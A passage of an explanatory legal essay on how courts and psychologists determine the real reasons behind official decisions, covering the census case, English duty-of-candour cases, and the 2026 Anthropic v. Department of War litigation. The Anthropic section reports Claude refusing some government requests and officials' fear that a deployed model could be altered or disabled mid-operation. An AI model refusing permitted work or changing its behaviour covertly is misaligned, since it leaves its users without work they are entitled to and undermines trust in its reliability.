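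Thomas also considered the facts one at a time, whereas Roberts relied on their combination. An official might reasonably consult another department, or have lawyers work on the justification for a policy she favours. If the other department's request were her real reason, she would be less likely to do both, leave the eventual justification out of her early discussions, and personally ask her counterpart for the request. Thomas would have used the presumption of regularity to resolve any remaining doubt in Ross's favour. He described it as a way to choose between "equally plausible" accounts, so it helps only if the innocent account is as plausible as the other, and the majority disagreed with Thomas that it was.

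Justice Thomas's warning about future litigation is harder to answer. He joked that a judge who distrusted the administration could arrange the facts on a corkboard, with pins and string, to make a conspiracy. As an example of a decision that different critics might attack, he described the Federal Communications Commission's 2015 move to reclassify broadband internet access in order to regulate it more strictly. A dissenting commissioner said the commission had changed its policy only because President Obama had told it to. Republican Senate staff later reported frequent contact with presidential advisers and concern among career staff. Thomas thought the majority's approach would support a serious claim of pretext against that order too.

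Under Roberts's test, a challenger would have to show that the commission's published reasons had played almost no part in its decision. Showing pressure from the White House would not be enough. Thomas also worried that opponents could use an allegation of pretext to obtain documents and depositions, and to delay a policy even if they eventually lost. The census case partly supports this fear, since delay kept the question off the form. It also suggests settling early what belongs in the record, because arguments about missing documents take up time that the parties may not have.

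### Claims that depend on motive

The challengers in the census case also claimed that Ross had violated the Constitution by acting partly out of hostility to immigrant communities of colour. Furman rejected this claim because he could not find that the pretext concealed discrimination. The claim required proof of a particular forbidden reason, and the documents did not show one.

Furman wrote that nobody could know whether the challengers would have succeeded if they had deposed Ross. The government's lawyer had more or less conceded that a deposition would have been the best evidence of Ross's intent. Shielding Ross from questioning therefore did the most harm to the claim that depended most on intent. Even so, a deposition might have added little, because Ross could have repeated under oath the defense of his decision that he had already given Congress. Its value would have been in making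 him explain the emails.

*Village of Arlington Heights*, the 1977 zoning case, is the usual starting point for inferring a discriminatory purpose from other evidence. Besides the sequence of events and departures from normal practice, Justice Powell suggested that courts look at:

- the effect of the decision, including whether it falls more heavily on one race;
- the historical background, especially any series of earlier official acts taken for discriminatory purposes;

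- the legislative or administrative history, including minutes, reports, and statements that members of the decision-making body made at the time.

He did not present the list as complete. The inquiry starts with the decision's effect, but effect alone does not prove purpose except in rare cases with a stark pattern, because a decision can burden one group for legitimate reasons.

Powell put live testimony from the decision-makers last. He wrote that members of a public body might have to testify about its purpose in extraordinary cases, but that even then a privilege would often prevent them from answering. Courts should usually avoid calling them, because an inquiry into official motives is "a substantial intrusion" into another branch of government. At the Arlington Heights trial, the judge had let the developer question board members about the information they had when they voted, but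 not about their motives. The Supreme Court found no abuse of discretion, partly because the developer had insisted that it did not need to prove motive. The judge's distinction between what officials considered and why they decided resembles the one in the older tax and rate cases.

A claim about motive weakens the government's case for the deliberative-process privilege. If the law forbids a particular motive, the internal discussion may be the best evidence of whether officials broke the law. Judge Silberman reasoned in the 1998 Comptroller case that letting the government invoke the privilege makes no sense when its intent is the issue. He limited the exception to claims where the Constitution or a statute makes motive the central question, so it doesn't cover a claim that a decision was merely unreasonable.

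Other judges are more cautious, with reason, since anyone can allege a bad motive in a complaint. They weigh the challenger's need for the documents against the harm to candid discussion. A judge can read disputed documents privately before deciding whether to release them, which reduces the risk that a weak allegation will force an agency to disclose its files.

Courts also disagree about whether the record rule applies to constitutional claims. Without it, supporters argue, challengers could escape the rule by adding a constitutional claim to an ordinary case. Opponents respond that an agency accused of discrimination or retaliation is unlikely to have put the proof in its own record. Thomas objected to the census ruling but distinguished this kind of claim. He wrote that if a challenger can use outside evidence to prove an unlawful bias at all, the analysis has nothing to do with whether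 the agency's explanation was arbitrary.

In August 2025, a federal trial court in California offered a workable compromise in *National TPS Alliance v. Noem*, finding that courts in the region typically allow discovery on constitutional claims that differ meaningfully from the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act. A challenger would qualify for discovery if she alleged retaliation, but not if she only relabeled her complaint about a poor explanation as a constitutional claim.

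### The Pentagon and Anthropic

That distinction mattered a year later in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic, an AI company, supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon under terms that prohibited using them for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked for permission to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

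On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply its services without the restrictions. On the 26th, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth directed his department in a post to make the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic.

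The statute Hegseth invoked covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national-security system. The government's full explanation was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, dated 2 March, three days after Trump and Hegseth announced their actions. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations. Anthropic replied that the government was punishing the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment.

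Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She decided the case on written evidence, without a trial, after concluding that the facts that mattered were not in dispute. To establish retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motivating factor. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without that motive. Lin stressed that showing it could have done the same was not enough. The burden shifts in much the same way under *Arlington Heights*.

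Much of Lin's evidence came from the officials' own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and of hiding behind "sanctimonious rhetoric". Even in his formal memo, Michael wrote that Anthropic had become a greater risk partly because it was using the negotiations for public relations and behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin therefore had more than timing as evidence of an interest in Anthropic's speech, whereas Furman had to infer Ross's priorities from a sequence of emails.

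She also found that the Pentagon's conduct did not fit a fear of sabotage. It had used Claude under the same restrictions for about two years, and had granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that the company was essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. In April, the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos.

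For the threat and the 4 March email, Lin cited documents that Anthropic had filed, rather than the administrative record. She held that she could consider them because review of a constitutional claim "is not limited to the administrative record". If she had applied the record rule to the retaliation claim, she could not have considered some of the clearest signs that the officials did not believe their own explanation.

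Dates also helped her to rule out one justification. In the lawsuit, the government relied on a leaked internal memo in which Amodei had harshly criticised the Pentagon. But the government's own index dated the article that revealed the memo to 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation. Nothing suggested that officials had known of the memo when they decided, so it could not have been one of their reasons.

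Anthropic also contradicted Michael's technical claims with evidence that it cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government offered nothing to rebut this. But officials can sincerely act on a mistaken fear, and Lin described a "core misunderstanding" of the technology. The error therefore undermined the justification more than it proved insincerity. Lin's finding about motive depended more on what the officials said and on how they treated Anthropic before and after the designation.

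### Punishment for speaking or for refusing?

The government argued that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused its terms without saying so publicly. This was its best argument, and some of the evidence fits it. Hegseth made his threat on 24 February, two days before Amodei's statement, and tied it to the contract. He carried it out at about the time the deadline expired. Lin treated the timing as a response to Amodei's public refusal, but the timing would probably have been much the same if Hegseth were punishing the refusal itself.

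Lin replied that news coverage had made the disagreement public before the meeting, and that she found no mention of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk until after that. The government had also said in a court filing that it worried about Anthropic secretly altering a model regardless of the contract. She took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by accepting the Pentagon's terms. That reading is open to question, because a lawyer's later account of a continuing risk is not direct evidence of what Hegseth would have done on 27 February if Anthropic had agreed.

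The government had kept negotiating after Anthropic's public statements, and argued that it would not have done so if speech had been the problem. Lin concluded instead that officials were pursuing two courses at once, and would have quietly made a deal after punishing the company in public. The emails are consistent with her account, but also with the government using the designation as leverage in a hard bargain over terms.

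As in the census case, the evidence against the stated reason is stronger than the evidence for any one alternative. The conduct that Lin described makes a real fear of sabotage hard to believe, but it is weaker evidence of whether the motive was anger at Anthropic's criticism or anger at its refusal. The best evidence that the criticism mattered is the references to the press in Michael's memo. Once Lin accepted that the criticism had been a substantial factor, the burden of proof fell on the government, so uncertainty about what Hegseth would have done without the criticism counted against him.

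Lin contrasted the case with the Ninth Circuit's *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* (2026), which the government won. The challengers there also alleged that officials had used national security as cover for retaliation. The executive order contained no retaliatory language, but an accompanying sheet of talking points included hostile remarks. The appeals court held that the order had legitimate national-security grounds and that the President would have issued it anyway. Lin reasoned that those remarks were stray comments, whereas Trump and Hegseth had put their hostility into the orders themselves.

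The distinction is sound, since words in an order are closer to the decision than words in a briefing sheet. But officials can easily adapt to it, and the presumption of regularity gives the most protection to those who are careful about what they write. If they keep their hostility out of the formal documents and give a plausible security justification, a court may treat the remaining evidence as stray remarks.

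### The appeals court in Washington

The Pentagon had also excluded Anthropic under a second statute. Anthropic challenged that exclusion directly in the federal appeals court in Washington and lost, by two votes to one, on 25 September 2026. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, rejected the retaliation claim. He found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, rather than for its advocacy on AI policy. Lin had rejected that account of the government's motive less than a month earlier.

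The two statutes explain some of the difference. The law in the California case requires a risk from "an adversary". The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the other law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it, and that the majority held that the supplier need not have a bad motive. Anthropic's practice of training Claude to refuse certain tasks was enough. The Pentagon could therefore justify this exclusion without calling the company a saboteur. It needed only to worry that Claude might not do what the military asked, and a dispute over contract terms would naturally raise that worry.

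The courts were also judging different actions. Lin considered Trump's order to the whole government and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic, which reached well beyond military systems. She thought such broad measures made little sense as protection against a compromised model. The case in Washington was about excluding Anthropic's products from the Pentagon's own supply chain, a narrower step that fits the security explanation better.

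Even so, the judges weighed similar facts differently. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an account of the ruling by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the Pentagon's version of Claude after deployment. The majority thought it was enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates. It also cited times when Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had since fixed the problems. Lin had examined a similar incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model. She found no sign that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with Anthropic's solution.

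Judge Karen Henderson dissented in Washington, but on statutory grounds, according to MeriTalk. She thought Congress meant to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, not to let the Pentagon label a contractor a security threat for rejecting its demands. A judge who takes that view can rule for the company without deciding why Hegseth acted.

Neither ruling has settled the matter. The government appealed against Lin's preliminary injunction of March 2026, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court had ruled. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reports that her later, permanent injunction still blocks one designation while the other remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear its case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC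 v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November.

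## How do courts outside the United States find an official's reasons?

English judges start by asking the public authority to explain its decision. Under the *duty of candour*, an authority facing judicial review must give the court a full and accurate account, including facts that hurt its case. English courts expect an official to write this explanation after the claim has begun, whereas US courts mostly keep to the record and shield officials from questions about their thinking. English courts therefore rely more on testimony and on the honesty of the people who give it.

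### How the English procedure works

Sir John Donaldson gave the classic statement of the duty in *R v Lancashire County Council, ex parte Huddleston* (1986), in which a student challenged the refusal of a grant. He compared judicial review to a card game in which the authority starts with nearly all the cards and must lay them face up. In the Court of Appeal's *Citizens UK v SSHD* (2018), Lord Justice Singh explained that an authority shares the court's interest in upholding the law and has no private interest to defend, so it must volunteer "the good, the bad and the ugly". He added that an authority can mislead a court by leaving out a fact or by producing a document without pointing out why it matters.

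In practice, officials file witness statements describing what they did and why, and attach the most important documents. Landmark Chambers' *Disclosure in judicial review* notes that the ordinary rules on disclosing documents apply only if the court orders it. Singh called the duty of candour "self-policing", because the authority and its lawyers decide what is relevant. A claimant who wants more disclosure must ask the judge to order it.

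Claimants used to have little chance of getting the documents behind a decision. *Tweed v. Parades Commission for Northern Ireland* (2006), a House of Lords case, began when an Orange lodge, part of a Protestant fraternal order, planned an Easter march through Dunloy, a village that was 97 per cent Catholic. The Parades Commission confined the marchers to a short stretch of road outside their hall. When a lodge member sued, the commission's chairman summarised a police report and four other documents in a sworn statement, but he would not produce them, because the commission had promised its informants confidentiality.

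Under the older rule, a judge would order disclosure only if the claimant first gave some reason to think the official's statement was wrong or incomplete. Lord Bingham called this "usually an impossible task without sight of the document". He wrote that even a careful summary may distort, so an authority that relies on a document should normally attach it. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, replaced the rule with a more flexible test, under which judges decide whether disclosure is necessary to resolve the case fairly. It ordered the commission to show the five documents to the trial judge alone, who would decide whether they identified informants and whether they added anything to the summaries.

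The Forest Service's opponents in *Blue Mountains* could not even get a list of the internal documents behind a decision. The claimant in *Tweed*, by contrast, knew what to ask for because the chairman had mentioned all five documents. The *Tweed* ruling is less helpful to someone who does not know that a document exists.

Judges can also let a claimant cross-examine officials, though they rarely do, since most judicial reviews concern law rather than disputed facts. They more often limit what an official can add in writing. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1996), a council refused to house a homeless man who said that harassment had driven his family from their previous home. The council wrote that it was not satisfied that the harassment had happened. After he sued, the official responsible swore that he had accepted the harassment claim but thought the family could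 reasonably have stayed. The Court of Appeal would not let the council change its reason. Later evidence may clarify a stated reason, and occasionally correct an error in its wording, but should not normally contradict it.

The official in *Ermakov* may have been telling the truth about what he thought. The court accepted the risk of excluding a true explanation because admitting later explanations would have let authorities find better reasons once they knew the objections.

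A court may also hold an authority's silence against it. *R (Das) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2014) concerned the immigration detention of a woman with a mental illness. Lord Justice Beatson warned that if a department does not produce evidence from the officials who know why it acted, the court may draw an *adverse inference*, a conclusion against a party that fails to produce evidence it should have. He thought the case for doing so was especially strong in judicial review, because the authority has a duty to explain. Such an inference may be enough to decide a case, but it does not identify the actual reason, since officials may keep quiet either because they have something to hide or because nobody remembers.

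### The Calais children

*Citizens UK* shows how a court can accept an incomplete explanation at a first hearing. In October 2016 the French authorities demolished a migrant camp in Calais known as the Jungle. British officials had to decide quickly which unaccompanied children had close relatives in the UK and could join them. Ninety officials interviewed children in 20-minute slots over three weeks. They turned down over 500 children who claimed to have family in Britain, and sent the French a spreadsheet that gave the reason for each refusal in a word or short phrase.

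Citizens UK, a charity, argued that the process was unfair. Julia Farman, who ran the Home Office unit responsible, told the High Court that her staff had been under extreme pressure and that nobody could have expected detailed letters. The court ruled for the government.

The Home Office had refused repeated requests for documents from the time, but better evidence came out through a different lawsuit, after someone referred to it in open court. Public Law Project (2019), a legal charity, notes that the disclosure came less than three weeks before the appeal. It included a statement by Cameron Bryson, a British official on loan to the French interior ministry. In December 2016 he had told the French that, on legal advice, the UK could not share detailed reasons because they might expose the Home Office to a legal challenge. The French had wanted the reasons so they could tell the children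 what to do next.

Officials had already written longer reasons on some interview forms, so lack of time could not fully explain the spreadsheet. On one Eritrean boy's form, an official had typed several lines about why the man claiming to be his uncle did not seem to be a relative. The Court of Appeal found that officials could easily have passed on brief reasons of this kind, and held the process unfair. The Law Gazette reports that the court also found a "serious breach" of the duty of candour.

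Farman's explanation was probably true but incomplete. Bryson also recalled that colleagues had worried about operational constraints and the effect on wider immigration policy. The Home Office seems to have had two reasons but told the High Court about only one. A witness can therefore mislead a court without stating a false reason. Cross-examining Farman about the pressure on her staff might only have confirmed what she had said.

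The search for further documents also relied on trust. Gary Cook, the policy official who apologised for the omission, assured the court that nothing else was relevant. A search of his inbox for "Calais" had returned 26,000 emails, and searches for "camp" and "children" had returned more. He reread only emails from a period of less than eight weeks, and only if their subject lines suggested a policy decision.

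### A leaked cable and a marine reserve

The UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Bancoult No 3) v Secretary of State* (2018) is a rare case in which officials were cross-examined about motive. Britain removed the inhabitants of the Chagos Islands, in the Indian Ocean, between 1971 and 1973, and a 2004 order prohibits them from returning. In April 2010, the Foreign Secretary, David Miliband, had the surrounding waters declared a marine reserve with a ban on commercial fishing. Olivier Bancoult, chair of the Chagos Refugees Group, claimed that the real purpose was to deprive the islanders of a livelihood and so make their return impractical.

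His main evidence was an American diplomatic cable that WikiLeaks had obtained and newspapers had published. It described a meeting on 12 May 2009 between US embassy staff and two British officials responsible for the territory, Colin Roberts and Joanne Yeadon. According to the cable, Roberts said there would be no "human footprints" or "Man Fridays" on the uninhabited islands, and that a marine park would "in effect, put paid to resettlement claims".

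The judge who permitted cross-examination did not see how a court could decide the case fairly without finding out what had happened at the meeting. Bancoult's barrister questioned Roberts about the cable paragraph by paragraph. Roberts would not say whether it was accurate, because the government neither confirms nor denies the contents of leaked documents. But he agreed he had told the Americans that a reserve would in effect end the resettlement claims. He called this "a recognition of a reality" that would apply if the reserve were entrenched in law. He denied saying "Man Fridays". He also denied that the reserve's purpose was to prevent resettlement, arguing that nobody could have kept such a policy quiet.

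On the third day, the trial court ruled that the barrister could not treat the cable as genuine, because an international convention protects embassy archives. The barrister asked Roberts no more questions. Yeadon then gave evidence and denied that Roberts had made the remark about resettlement, which Roberts had admitted making.

The UK Supreme Court held that the trial court should have admitted the cable. Nobody had shown that the leaked copy came from the London embassy's archive, and its contents were already public. But the judges held, by five votes to two, that admitting it could not have changed the result.

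Lord Mance, for the majority, first considered the officials' motives. He thought their evidence broadly agreed with the cable. The Americans, whose military used the islands, would have wanted to know what a reserve would do, so Roberts had reason to describe its consequences whatever its purpose. Mance also thought it unlikely that a British civil servant would admit an improper motive to foreign diplomats.

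Mance held that the decision was Miliband's own, even if the officials had a bad motive. An American environmental group had first proposed the reserve. After an independent scientist gave a presentation, Miliband's private secretary reported that Miliband was "fired up" about it. In March 2010, Yeadon advised him to take more time before making a final decision, but he went ahead. An election was due, and one official complained in an email that this looked like making policy "on the hoof for political time-tabling reasons". The trial judges inferred that Miliband expected the reserve to bring credit to the government and perhaps to himself. They also noted that the reserve could not have achieved the alleged purpose, because the 2004 order was what kept the islanders out and a later government could issue fishing licences again.

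Lord Kerr, dissenting, thought full use of the cable might have changed the trial court's view of the witnesses. He asked why an American diplomat would invent a phrase as striking as "Man Fridays". If Roberts had said it, his denial would make him less credible. The trial court had also never resolved the contradiction between him and Yeadon. Kerr quoted a judge's warning in *Gestmin*, a commercial case, against relying on witnesses' memories of conversations.

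Kerr is more persuasive than Mance about the witnesses. A record made within three days by someone with no apparent stake in the dispute was better evidence of the words used than denials in court years later. Even so, proving what was said would not have proved why the official supported the marine reserve. The phrase "Man Fridays" shows contempt for the islanders, but someone who holds them in contempt can still support a reserve for environmental reasons.

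Miliband's part in the decision was a bigger obstacle. Bancoult's barrister argued that the court should attribute the officials' motives to the minister. This reversed the *Carltona* principle, named after a 1943 case, under which English law often lets civil servants take decisions in a minister's name. Administrative Law Matters' *The Reverse Carltona* takes its title from this argument. Mance accepted that officials' motives would matter if a minister had left the decision to them or made it jointly with them, but Miliband had rejected their advice.

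Kerr answered that officials can influence a minister by choosing what to tell him. A week before the meeting with the Americans, Roberts had written to Miliband that a reserve would not calm the resettlement debate, though it could provide a context for measures "designed to weaken the movement". If Roberts privately believed that the reserve would end the islanders' claims, Miliband had acted without knowing something important. Mance objected that Bancoult had not argued the case this way, and that any civil servant's misconception could then undo a Cabinet decision. Kerr thought a concealed strategy was hardly a misconception. His argument deserves more weight in organisations where leaders usually accept their staff's recommendations. Here, officials urged delay when the minister was ready to act, which they had little reason to do if they were secretly trying to block resettlement.

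### Canada and India

In Canada, a tribunal's deliberations are normally secret, but a court may lift the secrecy if there are valid reasons to believe that the process was unfair. In *Tremblay v. Quebec (Commission des affaires sociales)* (1992), two members of a welfare tribunal had drafted a decision in a claimant's favour. The tribunal's president disagreed, and the case went to a meeting of all the members. One of the two then changed sides, and the president broke the tie against the claimant. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the tribunal's secretary could be made to answer questions about how these consultations worked.

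In *Commission scolaire de Laval v. Syndicat de l'enseignement de la région de Laval* (2016), the Court went further and let a teacher's union question three members of a school board's executive committee before an arbitrator. The committee had met in private and dismissed the teacher over his criminal record. Because it had acted as an employer, it could claim neither the secrecy that protects people who judge cases nor the protection that legislative bodies have against inquiries into their motives. As with the AI release committee, though, the three members might honestly give different reasons for the dismissal.

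When a Canadian court reviews an official's written reasons, it reads them together with the file. In *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov* (2019), an official had cancelled the citizenship certificate of a man born in Toronto to Russian spies. The Supreme Court looked to a report by the official's analyst for the reasoning behind the decision. A judge may use the record to understand a brief explanation, but may not supply a justification that the official never gave.

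India's rule on reasons given after a decision is stricter than England's. In *Mohinder Singh Gill v. Chief Election Commissioner* (1978), the Election Commission had cancelled a parliamentary poll in Punjab after violence disrupted the count. The Supreme Court held that judges must assess such an order by the reasons it contains, and that the authority cannot add new ones by affidavit.

### What happens when an authority is dishonest?

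*Ermakov* and the Indian rule, like *Chenery*, do not protect against a reason that officials invented before they announced the decision. To expose such a pretext, a court needs evidence that the authority would rather not disclose.

US courts rely on the challenger to find signs of bad faith, and can then order more disclosure than English judges seldom would consider. Canadian courts can question people about procedure if there is reason to suspect unfairness. English courts rely on the duty of candour, which requires officials and their lawyers to volunteer damaging facts. The lawyers owe duties to the court as well as to their client, which makes a lie harder to sustain, but they cannot disclose what officials have not told them. In *Citizens UK*, the missing facts emerged because another claimant had sued. The duty probably works best on officials who are honest but careless, though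 it also forces dishonest ones to commit to an account that documents may later contradict.

The Public Office (Accountability) Bill, which is before Parliament, would add criminal penalties in some settings. It is also called the Hillsborough Law, after the 1989 stadium disaster in which 97 Liverpool football supporters died. The police blamed the fans, and a 1991 inquest found the deaths accidental. Those findings were overturned in 2012, after an inquiry examined previously secret documents and exposed police wrongdoing (AP, 2026).

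The House of Commons passed the bill unanimously in July 2026, after the government agreed to include the intelligence services, with a secure process for sensitive information. The bill then went to the House of Lords and had not become law by 29 October, when PoliticsHome published *The Hillsborough Law is not being scrutinsed enough* (2026).

Mondaq's *The Hillsborough Law Bill* explains that public authorities and officials would have a statutory duty to be candid with inquiries and investigations. Breaching that duty or misleading the public would be a crime. The duty would also cover some private companies, such as a contractor whose defective software had harmed people. Ordinary judicial review would still depend on the existing duty of candour. Criminal liability would give officials a stronger reason to disclose an awkward document, but a prosecutor could act only after learning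 that the document existed.

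## How reliable are people's accounts of why they decided?

The threat of prosecution may stop an official from lying about her reasons, but not from being honestly wrong about them. Psychologists have disagreed since the 1970s about how often people make this mistake. Their experiments suggest that people can often describe the considerations they deliberately weighed but tend to miss other influences, and that they explain themselves just as readily when they are wrong.

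### Stockings and swapped photographs

The best-known evidence that people can be wrong about their own reasons comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In an apparent consumer survey, interviewers asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked about it directly.

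The two psychologists found the effect of position by accident, while trying unsuccessfully to influence people's choices by changing how the garments smelled. A study of 378 people choosing among four different nightgowns also showed a preference for the right-hand end. The psychologists suggested that shoppers may put off choosing until they have seen everything, which favours whatever they see last.

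Another of their experiments separated forgetting an influence from failing to recognise it. In it, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later answered questions such as one asking them to name a detergent. Learning a related pair doubled the average frequency of the expected answers, such as Tide, from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, yet they explained their answers by saying, for example, that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it. When the researchers asked about the word pairs, about a third of the students said that the pairs had probably had an effect. But for some answers, many more students claimed to have been influenced than the pairs could have influenced.

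Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain a choice by asking themselves what would plausibly cause it, rather than by remembering how they made it. Their best evidence is an experiment in which 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, where a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown while washing it. Some students read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving out the description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact that students reported, but 86 per cent of those who had read it said that it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted almost the same effect, so the readers' accounts of their own reactions were no more accurate than these guesses.

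On this theory, people give accurate reasons when the real influence was noticeable and seems a likely cause. They are then right for the same reason an outsider would be.

In a later experiment, reported in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reason. On three of the fifteen trials, he used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph instead. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed one, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes citing a feature that only the rejected face had. These explanations were about as detailed, emotional and confident as those for their real choices. In 2012, the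 same group found a similar effect with moral opinions. They secretly reversed two statements in people's completed questionnaires, and 69 per cent of participants accepted at least one of the reversals.

These experiments show that a fluent explanation can be wrong, but not how often explanations are wrong in ordinary life. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had mostly chosen situations where they expected people to make mistakes. They added that their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

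The stocking study also asked people to explain a difference that did not exist. A shopper may have chosen the right-hand pair because it felt softer to her. If so, she correctly reported the consideration she acted on, but did not know that the pair's position had made it seem softer. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that sceptics have misidentified what introspection is supposed to report. The distinction matters in court because courts usually need to know which consideration led to a decision, and seldom what made it persuasive. The position effect is also a pattern across the group. Some of the people who picked the right-hand pair would have picked it in any position, so they may have been right to deny that position influenced them.

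Other psychologists thought the sceptics had dismissed useful evidence. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* quotes Ericsson and Simon, who argued in 1984 that verbal reports were a rich source of data that researchers could combine with other data. Neither side had yet measured how accurately people know what they weighed in an ordinary choice between options with different strengths.

### When people know what they weighed

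*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough attempt to test people's accounts of their decisions. In its main studies, each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch. Every option had nine attributes, such as a home's size or the traffic nearby. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute.

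The researchers estimated the same weights from the choices. In the textbook model, a person values a home at

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

where each x is the home's score on an attribute and each w is the weight she puts on it. She picks the home with the higher V. If she nearly always takes the larger home whatever else differs, the model will give size a large weight. Many people take shortcuts instead, such as looking only at the attribute they care about most. Earlier studies had assumed that everyone did the full calculation, which would make an honest report of a shortcut look like an error. Morris and colleagues fitted models with and without shortcuts, and found that only 40 per cent of people did the full calculation.

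Observers recruited for the study saw all of another person's choices and had to work out that person's weights and method. The observers earned a bonus for accuracy, but the people who had made the choices did not.

| | Homes, first study | Homes, second study | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and estimated weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, leaving out people who used only one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
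| Average correlation for observers | 0.63 | not tested | 0.32 |
| People who described their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the reported weights rose and fell exactly in line with the estimated ones, and a correlation of 0 would mean that they had no linear relationship. People were therefore good at saying which attributes had mattered to them. They were less good at describing how they had combined those attributes, but still did much better than the 17 per cent expected from guessing. They also did better than the observers, which is hard to explain if people only infer their reasons from their own behaviour or from common beliefs about how people choose.

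The results surprised specialists. The researchers asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes, and the average guess was 0.44. Only three of them guessed as high as 0.80. Senior academics were the least accurate.

These findings conflict less with the stocking study than they seem to. Morris and colleagues gave people a list of attributes, told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and asked for their reports straight afterwards. They compared reports about the listed attributes with choices between options that varied in those attributes. Someone could describe perfectly how much weight she gave each of the nine attributes and still not know that something unlisted, such as an option's place in a row, had swayed her.

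Accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect in some people to worse than chance in others. None of the traits the researchers measured explained the difference, including people's ratings of their own self-insight. A witness's certainty that she knows her own mind is therefore little help in deciding whether to believe her.

After seeing 100 of a person's choices, an observer could infer fairly well what she valued in a home, though not in a film. The researchers also judged accuracy by conduct rather than testimony, treating the pattern in a person's choices as the truth about her weights. Both methods needed many similar decisions. A court examining one rezoning vote, or an auditor examining one model release, cannot estimate weights this way and must look for other evidence.

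### From shoppers to committees

None of these experiments studied a board or an agency that deliberated for months and kept minutes. Some of their lessons probably still apply.

The tendency to report plausible causes is probably at least as strong in organisations, where staff learn from policies which reasons are respectable. Suppose a manager approves a release after a favourable safety test and shortly before a deadline. She will probably credit the test if it persuaded her, but she may also sincerely credit it if the deadline persuaded her, because the test was prominent and is the sort of thing that should persuade a manager.

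Her statement would then be weak evidence that the test was the actual reason. Suppose, for illustration, that she would credit the test 95 per cent of the time if it was the actual reason and 80 per cent of the time if it was not. An auditor who thought the two possibilities equally likely before hearing her should then put the chance that the test was the actual reason at 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or about 54 per cent. Asking more managers who share her assumptions would not help much. The auditor would learn more from evidence that is likely under one explanation and unlikely under the other, such as a message from before the test that treats the launch as settled.

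The effect of where stockings lie on a table is a poor guide to how a committee decides, because people who spend weeks on a decision can compare the options several times, and colleagues can challenge a weak reason. But deliberation may not expose every hidden influence. In another study that Nisbett and Wilson describe, 60 students guessed how their fellow students would behave in various experiments, some after learning how one person had behaved. Those who had learned this reported relying moderately on the example, whether it had strongly affected their guesses or not affected them at all. The first figure that a committee sees could influence its members in the same way, although the study did not test that.

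People may also find it hard to see how others influence them. Latané and Darley, whose work Nisbett and Wilson also discuss, found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders are present. Participants denied that the others had affected them, no matter how the researchers phrased the question. Colleagues in a meeting argue openly, so a member can often name who changed her mind, but she may find it harder to say whether she kept quiet because everyone else had.

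The swapped photographs have no close equivalent in a decision with a written record, because the record shows which option the organisation chose. The experiments are more comparable to cases where someone explains a decision that other people largely made. An executive may sign findings that her staff drafted, as Henry Wallace did in the stockyards case, and could later give sincere reasons for them that played no part in the drafting. The experiments make this more credible, but they do not measure how common it is.

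Even perfect self-knowledge would not have given the AI release committee a reason that most of its members shared.

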